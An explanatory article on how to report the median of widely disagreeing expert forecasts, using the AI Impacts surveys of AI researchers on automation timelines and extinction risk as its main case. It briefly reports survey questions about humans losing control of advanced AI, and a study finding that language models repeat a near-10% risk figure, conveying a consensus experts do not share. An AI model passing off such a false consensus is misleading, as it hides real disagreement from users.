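# Reporting the Median of Expert Forecasts That Disagree Widely

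## What the median of a set of forecasts tells you and what it leaves out

Governments, central banks and research groups often ask experts to forecast things nobody can yet measure, such as next year's inflation, the number of people an epidemic will put in hospital, the year a technology will arrive or the chance of a catastrophe. Each expert gives a number or a set of probabilities, and the answers may differ by a few tenths of a percentage point or by centuries. The organisers usually publish one figure, the median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. At least half of the experts answered at or below it, and at least half at or above it.

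Francis Galton argued for the median in 1907, using 787 guesses of an ox's dressed weight from a livestock show. Galton wrote that the middle guess was the voice of the people, because a majority of the voters would condemn any other guess "as too low or too high". Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected some copying errors using Galton's worksheets. The median guess was 1,208 lb, and the mean was 1,197 lb, which matched the ox's dressed weight. A quarter of the guesses were 1,162 lb or lower, and a quarter were 1,236 lb or higher. With guesses this close together, the median and mean differed by only 11 lb, under 1% of the weight, and either would have been a fair summary. Forecasts of new technologies and rare disasters are seldom this close together.

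### Three invented panels

Three invented panels, small enough to check by hand, show what happens when the answers spread out.

| Panel | Answers | Median | Mean | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the year of some event | 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2045, 2060, 2100, 2200 | 2035 | about 2062 | 2030 to 2060 |
| 2: the probability of some event | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 50, 90% | 5% | about 19% | 1% to 15% |
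| 3: the year of some event, with two camps | 2028, 2030, 2030, 2032, 2070, 2075, 2075, 2100 | 2051 | 2055 | 2030 to 2075 |

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The mode is the most common answer. A percentile is a position in the ordered list of answers. A quarter of the answers lie at or below the 25th percentile, and three quarters lie at or below the 75th. The median is the 50th percentile. The interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile and covers the middle half of the answers.

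Panel 1's forecasts are skewed, with a long tail on one side. The early answers are within a few years of one another, but the late ones extend to 2200 and pull the mean to 2062, later than seven of the nine members forecast. Panel 2's forecasts are also skewed. Their mode is 0%, their median is 5% and their mean is 19%, and a headline reporting any of the three would be arithmetically correct.

The same terms apply to a single person's forecast if that person gives probabilities for the possible outcomes. Suppose an expert gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030, 25% spread evenly over the next ten years, 15% between 2041 and 2100, and 10% later or never. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total of the probabilities reaches 50%. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028, even though the expert sees a 75% chance that the event will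 not happen by the end of that year. A cumulative curve plots the running total year by year, and a reader can find any percentile on it.

In the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, around 60 respondents each assign probabilities to a fixed set of inflation ranges. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) explains how to calculate summary figures from these probabilities. The mean is the average of the ranges' midpoints, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the point where the cumulative probability reaches 50%, and the mode lies in the range with the most probability. The top range has no upper end, and in 2022 and 2023 some forecasters put a good deal of probability into it. The mean and variance of their forecasts then depended partly on where the analyst chose to close that range. The median does not depend on that choice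 unless at least half of the probability lies in the open range.

### What the median is good for

Organisers of surveys about distant dates prefer the median mainly because it does not change when an extreme forecast becomes more extreme. If the last member of Panel 1 had said 3000 instead of 2200, the mean would have moved from 2062 to 2151 and the median would have stayed at 2035. If that member had said "never", the panel would have had no mean.

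The median also minimises the total absolute error, which is the sum of the distances between the published number and each answer. For Panel 1 this total is 286 years from 2035 and 351 years from 2062. Moving the published number one year later than 2035 puts it a year further from five answers and a year closer to four, so the total rises. Moving it a year earlier also raises the total. The mean instead minimises the sum of the squared distances, which gives a very distant answer much more weight. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats both results as well known. A panel therefore has no single best summary until somebody chooses how to measure errors. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, makes the same point about individual forecasters, who can work out the optimal number to issue if they know the error measure in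 advance.

*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) explains that the median is closer to the truth than about half of the individual answers, wherever the truth lies. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median was further off. But the median can still be far from the truth. If the event in Panel 1 happens in 2150, the median is wrong by 115 years, even though it is closer than the earlier dates that four members gave.

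Changing the scale does not move the median either. Counted from 2026, the answers in Panel 1 are waits of 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 19, 34, 74 and 174 years. The middle wait is 9 years, which is 2035 again. The mean does depend on the scale. The average wait is 36 years, or 2062, but a researcher who thinks the step from 2 years to 4 matters as much as the step from 50 to 100 would average the logarithms of the waits and convert the result back, which gives 13 years, or 2039.

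When a panel has an even number of members, its median can depend on the scale used, because the organisers usually publish the point halfway between the two middle answers. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. The halfway point is 5.5% if one averages the probabilities, but 3.2% if one converts them to odds (1 to 99 and 1 to 9) and averages those on a logarithmic scale.

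### What the median cannot show

Nine people who all said 2035 would have the same median as Panel 1, so a reader who sees only the median can't tell whether a panel agreed or gave answers spanning 172 years.

The median is just as uninformative about the tails. If the two highest answers in Panel 2 were 16% and 17% instead of 50% and 90%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would drop from 19% to about 7%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing the event would want to know which set of answers the panel gave. For some purposes, such as designing a sea wall, the 95th percentile may matter more than the median.

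In Panel 3, four members expect the event around 2030 and four expect it in 2070 or later. The median is 2051, halfway between the two middle forecasts, 2032 and 2070, and 19 years from the nearest forecast. The middle half, 2030 to 2075, does show that the members disagree, but a reader would naturally take the middle of that range as the most likely part, and no forecasts fall there. A ninth member who said 2030 would move the median to 2032, while one who said 2075 would move it to 2070, so the choice of one extra member can change the published date by 38 years.

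Economists met this difficulty early, because newspapers called the average of a business survey the "consensus". Zarnowitz and Lambros (*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, 1992, first published in 1987) warned that there may be no meaningful consensus when forecasts are widely scattered or fall into several clusters. They traced such patterns to large differences between the forecasters' models. When forecasts fall into two clusters, the experts often disagree about how the process they are forecasting works, and an average of their dates matches neither theory.

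### Spread, own uncertainty and sampling error

People who report on panels use the word "uncertainty" for three quantities that can move independently.

The spread is how far the experts' answers differ, while an expert's own uncertainty is the range of outcomes that person thinks possible. Zarnowitz and Lambros described four ways the two can combine. Forecasters can agree or disagree, and in either case each can be confident or unsure. For example, they can agree on a number that each regards as little better than a guess. A list of single answers doesn't show which case applies, because it holds no information about anyone's own uncertainty.

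Zarnowitz and Lambros used data from an American survey, running since 1968, that asked the same forecasters for both single numbers and probabilities. They found that the standard deviation (the usual measure of width) of the single numbers was generally smaller than the average standard deviation of the forecasters' own distributions, particularly for short horizons. Anyone who judged the forecasters' confidence by how closely they agreed would have thought them more confident than they were.

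Where a survey does collect full distributions, the two quantities add up exactly:

**Total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts**

In symbols, for N experts with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², and with μ̄ for the average of the means:

σ²(total) = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

Suppose we pick an expert at random and then draw an outcome from that expert's distribution. The difference between the outcome and the panel's mean is the difference between the outcome and the expert's own mean, plus the difference between the expert's mean and the panel's. When we square this sum and average it over all outcomes and experts, the cross term is zero because each expert's outcomes average to that expert's mean. The outcome's variance is therefore the average variance of the experts' distributions plus the variance of the experts' means.

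Suppose the years in Panel 1 are the means of the members' distributions, and each distribution has a standard deviation of 20 years. The variance within experts is then 400 and the variance between them is about 2,850, so disagreement accounts for seven-eighths of the total. For the European Central Bank's survey, by contrast, *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) finds that forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for nine-tenths of the total when the inflation forecast is at the bank's 2% target. When the forecast falls below the target, the forecasters disagree more, but each stays as confident as before. Anyone who tracked only the average forecaster's confidence would miss this change.

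Sampling error is how far the panel's median may lie from the median of all the experts the organisers could have asked. If the nine members of Panel 1 are a random draw from a large profession, each forecast has an even chance of falling below the profession's median, so the chance that at most one of the nine does is 10 in 512. The chance that at most one falls above it is the same. A range from the second-earliest answer to the second-latest, here 2029 to 2100, therefore contains the profession's median about 96% of the time.

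If 900 members of the profession answered, a hundred for each of the nine years in Panel 1, the same reasoning would shrink the 95% range for the median to the single year 2035, while the middle half of the forecasts would still run from 2030 to 2060. A large survey can therefore correctly report a very narrow margin of error for its median even though its respondents disagree by decades. The margin describes how well the organisers have located the middle of expert opinion. It gives no information about when the event will happen, and it does not account for the risk that the experts who replied differ from those who did not.

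### Pooling and quantile averaging

If experts supply full distributions, the organisers can publish a combined distribution instead of a single number. The two common ways of combining the experts' distributions give very different results when the experts disagree.

Suppose one expert expects a value of 10 and another expects 30, and both have normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a standard deviation of 2. Pooling their forecasts means averaging the probabilities they give to a result at or below a chosen value. The first expert gives a result of 12 or less a probability of 84% and the second gives it practically 0%, so the pooled probability is 42%. For 20 or less, the probabilities are practically 100% and 0%, which average to 50%. For 28 or less, they are practically 100% and 16%, which average to 58%.

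Quantile averaging averages the experts' values at each percentile. If two experts give normal forecasts with medians of 10 and 30 and standard deviations of 2, their 16th percentiles are 8 and 28, which average 18. Their medians average 20, and their 84th percentiles, 12 and 32, average 22. The result is a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes pooling as averaging the cumulative curves vertically and quantile averaging as averaging them horizontally.

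| | Quantile averaging | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | about 10 |
| Shape | one hump, at 20 | two humps, at 10 and 30 |
| Chance of a result between 16 and 24 | about 95% | about 0.1% |

The first expert gives a result of 20 or more a chance of about one in 3.5 million, and the second gives the same chance to a result of 20 or less. Yet averaging their quantiles produces a forecast that puts high probability on a result very near 20. By the formula above, the pooled variance is 4 within experts plus 100 between them, or 104, so the standard deviation is about 10.2.

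According to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, the two methods always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows that this narrowness can mislead because the variance of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts are. If the second expert's forecast moves from 30 to 300, the combined forecast becomes 155, but its standard deviation is still 2.

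Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that quantile averaging is nevertheless the sensible choice if one believes the forecasts are noisy estimates of one true distribution, because the differences between them are then error and ought to cancel. If one believes the forecasts are rival accounts of what may happen, the differences are part of the uncertainty, and pooling keeps them. In this second case, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret each expert's weight in the pool as the probability that the expert's distribution is the true one.

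Howerton and colleagues tried pooling and quantile averaging on four simulated models of an epidemic among 1,000 people, two of which assumed that immunity wears off. In those two models, the disease either died out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases in the year, or became permanent, with 1,500 to 2,000. Pooling kept the upper peak of the combined forecast at 1,500 to 2,000 cases, but quantile averaging moved it to between 1,000 and 1,500, a range between the two outcomes.

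COVID-19 forecasters have since scored both pooling and quantile averaging against real epidemics. Pooling can produce a combined forecast that is too wide, and quantile averaging can produce one that is too narrow when the individual forecasts are already overconfident. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) therefore proposes averaging at an angle between the vertical (pooling) and the horizontal (quantile averaging).

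A published median forecast is quantile averaging at a single percentile, since the organisers take the median of the experts' 50% points. Pooling the experts' distributions first does not change the result for the two experts above, whose pooled median is also 20. But the full pooled distribution has two peaks, which show readers that values near the middle are less likely than values near either peak.

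For a yes-or-no event, pooling means taking the mean of the probabilities. A reader who considers each member of Panel 2 equally likely to be right should therefore act on a 19% chance, nearly four times the median of 5%. But they have a reason to stay with the median if they suspect that the member who answered 90% misread the question.

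## A survey of AI researchers that gave both 2047 and 2116

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work, and 2,778 replied. The forecast was 2047 under one wording of the question and 2116 under another. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives both years in the abstract of its 2024 preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues) and keeps both in the peer-reviewed version, published in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

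This was the third round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, after rounds in 2016 and 2022. The team contacted people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part. About 15% of those with working addresses answered.

Both 2047 and 2116 are now out of date as estimates. AI Impacts has since published a fourth round of the survey, taken in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that its median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. The 2023 respondents had put the same milestone in 2050. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which its AI agents had found. One early surprise does not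 refute a forecast that spreads its probability over many decades, but other forecasts are now much earlier too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

The raw answers from the 2023 round are public, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines every step between those answers and the headline number.

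### Two definitions of nearly the same event

The team defined the all-tasks milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The all-occupations milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), is the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, the team told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think "feasibility, not adoption".

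An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every job, so full automation of labor should already have arrived or be very close. The survey team expected similar answers for this reason. The answers were far apart, and in the wrong order, in every round:

| Round | 50% chance of all tasks by | 50% chance of all occupations by | Gap |
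|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the all-tasks question began by asking people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Before the all-occupations question, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They named computer and mathematical work most often. Thinking through particular jobs may have led them to give later dates. From test interviews, the team also suspected that some people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or read the occupations question as being about adoption despite the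 instruction. These differences all occurred together, so the data can't separate their effects.

### Two ways to ask for a date

The team wrote every timing question in two forms and randomly assigned each respondent to one form throughout. In the fixed-probability form, respondents estimated in how many years a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-year form, they estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 50 years. For all tasks the longest period was 40 years, because of a mistake in an earlier questionnaire that the team kept for consistency.

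These are the median answers to the fixed-probability questions, in years from 2023:

| | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| All occupations | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years |

And these are the median answers to the fixed-year questions:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
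| All tasks | 10% | 30% | 50% | – |
| All occupations | 0% | 2% | – | 10% |

For all tasks, the fixed-probability group's forecast reached 50% at 20 years and the fixed-year group's at 40. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so a gap this large is an effect of the question's wording.

For all occupations, the fixed-probability group gave a 10% chance at 40 years and 50% at 70, while the fixed-year group gave only 10% for within 50 years. A person could consistently believe both 50% at 70 years and 10% within 50, but a straight line between the fixed-probability group's two answers gives about 23% at 50 years, more than double the fixed-year group's figure.

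The effect also appears for nearer, more concrete milestones. For retail salespeople, the median fixed-year respondent gave a 90% chance of automation by 2073, while at least 85% of the fixed-probability respondents put their 90% date earlier.

Grace and colleagues found that fixed-year questions produced later dates in all three rounds, but they do not know which form of question is more accurate. The dates may differ partly because someone who doubts the event will ever happen can easily enter 0% or 5% for a given year, but has to reject the question to avoid giving a date for 50%. Some respondents did so by typing "never" or "infinity".

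Other surveys have not always found a difference between the two forms. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used both forms in May 2024 to ask 582 AI researchers when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. The raw medians differed for the latest dates, with the fixed-year group giving a 70% chance by 2100 and the fixed-probability group giving a 90% chance by the same year. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, the team found no significant difference (p = 0.88). Respondents could not answer "never" to a fixed-probability question, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made those dates too early.

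The spread within each group was at least as large as the gap between the groups. Among people who were asked the same question about the chance that AI could do all tasks within 40 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 10% to 95%. For the number of years until automation of all occupations would be 50% likely, the middle 70% ran from 20 to 200.

### From three points per person to one year

Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative curve. After cleaning the data, the team calculated a headline number from those points in two steps.

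They first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of smooth, right-skewed curves that start at zero, with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. If a respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the software chose the gamma curve F that made this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

They then averaged the N fitted curves at each year t:

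F̄(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t)

The headline year is the year in which F̄ reaches 50%. For all tasks, F̄ reaches 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probability group and 34 years in the fixed-year group. With the groups combined, it does so after 24 years, in 2047.

Averaging probabilities in this way is pooling, and 2047 is the year in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%. It is not the date the median expert gave, though people often describe it that way. The average can be 50% even when hardly anyone's own probability is close to that.

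Pooling does handle answers of "never" well. Grace and colleagues entered them as 100,000,000 years. If they had averaged the dates directly, the mean time until a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated would have been about 784,000 years. With about 390 people answering, three entries of "never" are enough to produce a mean that large. When the team averages probabilities instead, a person who says "never" adds zero in every year of interest, and the team found that the size of the placeholder made no difference.

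The curve fitting is cruder, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points. Adamczewski found that the software often matched two of the points closely and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% probability by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He refitted everyone's answers with curves of his own design that pass exactly through all three points, and also with several standard families, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

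That is reassuring about the fitting, but no fitting method can make up for missing answers. Nobody in the fixed-year group answered a question about any year after 2073, and their median probability for all occupations by then was 10%. So for about half the respondents, the part of the curve that produces 2116 comes from the mathematical shape the analyst chose to extend their answers.

### The same answers, analysed again

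Adamczewski made four changes and rated his confidence that each is an improvement. He replaced the gamma curves (high confidence), added a display of how far the respondents disagreed (very high), merged the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast (moderate), and used the median of the respondents' curves instead of the survey team's mean (very low).

He chose the median because the result is the same whether an analyst takes the median of the probabilities in each year or the median of the years at each probability. He suspected that this was a theorem but didn't have a proof to hand. It is true because each person's curve only rises, so half of the respondents give at least 50% by 2060 exactly when half of them have a 50% date of 2060 or earlier. The same holds for any other year and probability. His method is therefore quantile averaging, with the median in place of the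 mean at each percentile.

Averaging the log odds was not an option, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

The survey team's method and his give these dates:

| | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the team's method on occupations gives 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

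The merged forecast combines two sets of answers that disagree by more than sixty years, yet its range from 20% to 80% is 55 years wide, narrower than the range for either set alone. Its 80% date is earlier than both of the dates above it in the table.

Taking the median causes much of this, as the answers about occupations show. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. If 51 people in a hundred say 0% and 49 say 100%, the mean is 49% and the median is 0%. If two people then switch from 0% to 100%, the mean rises to 51% and the median jumps to 100%. A median curve therefore stays low until about half the respondents have crossed over and then climbs steeply, which makes a split among respondents look like a confident forecast. The answers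 for all tasks were also skewed, but Adamczewski found no strong split into two clusters in any year.

Whether the mean or the median gives better forecasts is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from epidemic forecasting. Adamczewski doesn't claim to have settled it.

### A narrow band around a wide disagreement

The survey team's chart shows the combined forecast as a thick line with a narrow shaded band around it, marked as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows sampling error. To calculate it, the team drew new samples from the real respondents, with repeats allowed, recalculated the average curve each time and marked where 95% of the results fell. A casual reader could easily misread the band as containing 95% of the researchers' forecasts, or as having a 95% chance of containing the event.

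With this many respondents, the band has to be thin however much they disagree. Answers between 0% and 100% cannot have a standard deviation above 50 percentage points, and 1,714 people answered on all tasks. The standard error of their average is therefore at most 50/√1714, or 1.2 points, so the band can reach only about 2.4 points above or below the line.

Grace and colleagues explain in the caption that the band is thinner than in 2022 because the sample grew, and that respondents' predictions did not converge. They also drew a random selection of individual forecasts as faint lines, which AI Impacts pointed to in a blog post, writing that individuals "disagreed a lot". But readers have to read the caption to learn why the band is thinner, and have to judge the spread of the faint lines by eye.

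Adamczewski dropped the band and shaded the middle half of the individual curves. For 2048, the middle half of the merged answers runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, so a quarter of the researchers put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, it runs from 25% to 100%. He tried wider ranges and found that shading 95% of the curves would cover nearly the whole plot. The middle half was the widest range he thought still informative, a sign of how little these researchers agreed.

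Researchers may not see how divided they are. The team asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when the all-tasks milestone would arrive, and 44% said "Not much", while 10% said "A lot".

### Which of the two dates people repeated

Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of those gave only the all-tasks date, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

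Seven articles from the top of one search are a small sample. Still, if the six authors who quoted a single date had each picked it by tossing a coin, all six would have picked the all-tasks date only one time in 64. The count doesn't show their motives. The all-tasks date comes first in the abstract and is closer to what most people mean by human-level AI, so an author in a hurry would have picked it without any wish to make AI seem near.

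Journalists did the same. VentureBeat based its headline on a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks in 20 years. In October 2025, the trade-news site PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* and presented the survey as released that month, though the researchers had answered it two years earlier.

A report that gives both dates can still mislead readers about the gap between them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, lead with 2047 and give 2116 in the next sentence. They explain that the later milestone "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey team had told respondents that it did not require deployment. A later chapter lists the gap as a wording effect, but it describes the all-tasks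 question in words from a different survey, about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Someone who relied on either passage would think that the researchers had dated two different events, and would have no reason to doubt either date.

### What to write instead, and whether to merge

Adamczewski suggests three ways to word the result. In the longest, the median expert thinks automation of all tasks or occupations is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. It adds that experts disagreed substantially, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. A shorter version describes automation as "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and says it "probably will (80%)" be feasible by 2103. In the shortest, experts think that "full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". He would prefer any of these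 to the median year alone.

The longest version is by far the best because it gives both the range of outcomes and the spread between people, and keeps them separate. "The median expert thinks" is a simplification, since nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103. The middle respondent for one year may also be a different person from the middle respondent for the other.

The shorter version would read the same if all 2,778 researchers had agreed. The shortest also drops the probabilities, so a reader can't tell that the range covers 60% of the forecast and that a fifth of it comes before 2048. Anyone planning for an early arrival would care about that fifth, and would care even more that the survey team's own method puts the chance for all tasks at 20% by 2031.

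All three depend on merging the two milestones. Adamczewski argues that the two questions ask about the same event in different words, and that readers will remember only one number. If the authors don't supply a combined one, people will pick whichever date suits them, as the citation count suggests they already do. He adds that the survey team can't object to merging in principle, because every figure it publishes merges fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which differ by 17 years for all tasks.

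His point about consistency is a good one, and six out of seven authors dropped one of the dates even though the team printed both in the abstract. But the merged forecast's middle year is 2073, 50 years after the survey, and two of the groups gave answers for exactly that distance. The median respondent to the fixed-probability question about tasks put the chance at 90% by then, while the median respondent to the fixed-year question about occupations put it at 10%. The merged forecast gives 50%, far from either group's median answer.

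One could defend that 50% if the two questions are noisy measurements of a single belief, the condition under which Howerton and colleagues defended quantile averaging. Nobody knows whether that condition holds here. If respondents had different events in mind, because they were thinking about physical work or about adoption, then 2073 doesn't correspond to any single event. The date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered about tasks as about occupations, and Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers to make the two count equally. Had he counted every respondent once, the date would have been earlier.

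Merging also makes the range he was most confident about adding harder to interpret. The middle half, from 1% to 60%, contains disagreement between people and disagreement between questions, and the reader can't separate them. He concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", and regards this as a philosophical point, but it seems a practical one for a minister or a journalist. The panel's date moves by 69 years when "occupations" replaces "tasks" in the question. Readers need to know this to judge how far to rely on the panel's dates, and a single merged date hides it.

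Merging would not end the selective quoting either, because Adamczewski wants the separate results to stay available, and anyone who prefers 2047 could still find it. Keeping the milestones separate takes no more space than his shorter versions: "In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 when asked about all tasks, and by 2116 when asked about all occupations." If there is room, a second sentence could add that even among people asked the same question, the chance of reaching the all-tasks milestone within 40 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 95%.

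## The median 5% chance of human extinction from AI

The 2023 survey also asked researchers about the worst outcomes AI might cause. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in early January 2024 all reported some version of the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% was the median of answers that ranged from 0% to 100%, and the question covered more than extinction.

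### Four questions and their answers

The team asked every respondent to assume that AI would reach the all-tasks milestone at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for AI's overall long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Later in the survey, each respondent received one of three further questions at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They named different causes, and one set a deadline. These are the 2023 results, from Grace and colleagues and from the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025):

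| Question | Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Overall impact | share of the 100% given to "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

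Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", and the medians are all 5% or 10%, but respondents gave a higher median and a higher mean on the control question than on the general question. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 respondents had made the same mistake. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story about how something happens can seem more likely than the broader event that includes it.

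The median for the overall-impact question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023 and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The means for the general and control questions, which the team introduced in 2022, were nearly the same in 2022 and 2023. A separate 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers used the same five outcomes and had a median of 2% for "extremely bad".

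### What the median leaves out

The middle half of the answers to the general question spanned 19 percentage points, as a range from 1% to 20% would. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. So at least one researcher in twenty answered 0% or a number that rounds to it, and at least one in twenty answered 70% or more.

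People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so the median moves in jumps. Of the 1,321 people who answered the general question, about 620 (47%) said 10% or more. If about 40 more had said 10%, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%. On the control question, 51% of people said 10% or more, and the median was 10%. A difference of about four percentage points in the share of people who said 10% or more was therefore enough to change the headline figure from 5% to 10%.

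The text of both versions of the paper describes the last column as the share of people who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. That can't be right, because if 51% had answered the control question with more than 10%, its median would have been above 10%. The correct description, "at least a 10% chance", is in the preprint's abstract.

The result is usually summarized as half of researchers giving at least a 5% chance. That is accurate, but so is saying that half gave 5% or less. Both summaries leave out that 47% of the researchers gave 10% or more and that some were near certainty. Grace (2023), writing about the 2022 results, also warned against reading the median as "about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes". The 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gave, and most respondents on either side expect humanity to survive.

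As in the invented Panel 2, pooling the answers gives 16.2%, far above the median of 5%. The one in twenty respondents who answered 70% or more account for at least 3.5 points of the 16.2%. The newspapers reported 5%, while from the same answers PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, lists the 2023 result as an average "between 14 and 19.4%, depending on how the question is phrased".

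### How "half of AI researchers" spread

The 2022 round of the survey produced a more alarming headline number. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in *The New York Times* that half of the over 700 researchers surveyed about future AI risk saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

The round had 738 respondents, but only 162 of them answered the control question, which had a median of 10%. Another 149 answered the general question and 559 answered the overall-impact question, both of which had a median of 5%.

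The "half" is better supported than the "over 700". In 2022, 48% of the 559 people who answered the overall-impact question gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. When the team repeated the control question in 2023 with four times as many people, 51% again gave at least 10%. The newspaper version omitted the cause named in the question, and that a random group of the respondents' colleagues, who saw a broader question, gave a median half as high.

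The 2023 results also changed as they spread. AI Impacts, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, announced a "Median 5% or more on advanced AI leading to human extinction or similar". The popular-science site IFLScience reported that "the mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent", although the mean was 16.2%. It also copied the mistaken "greater than 10 percent" from the paper. Grace's website lists a 2025 piece in *The Times* headlined "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity", although a researcher who gives 5% thinks the odds are 19 to 1 against it.

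AI systems now repeat this kind of figure too. In November 2026 Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, compared with 23 for the researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and that AI systems may convey a consensus that people do not have. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk will probably get an answer near 10%, without learning that a quarter of the researchers put it at about 1% or lower and another quarter at about 20% or higher.

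### Objections to the questions

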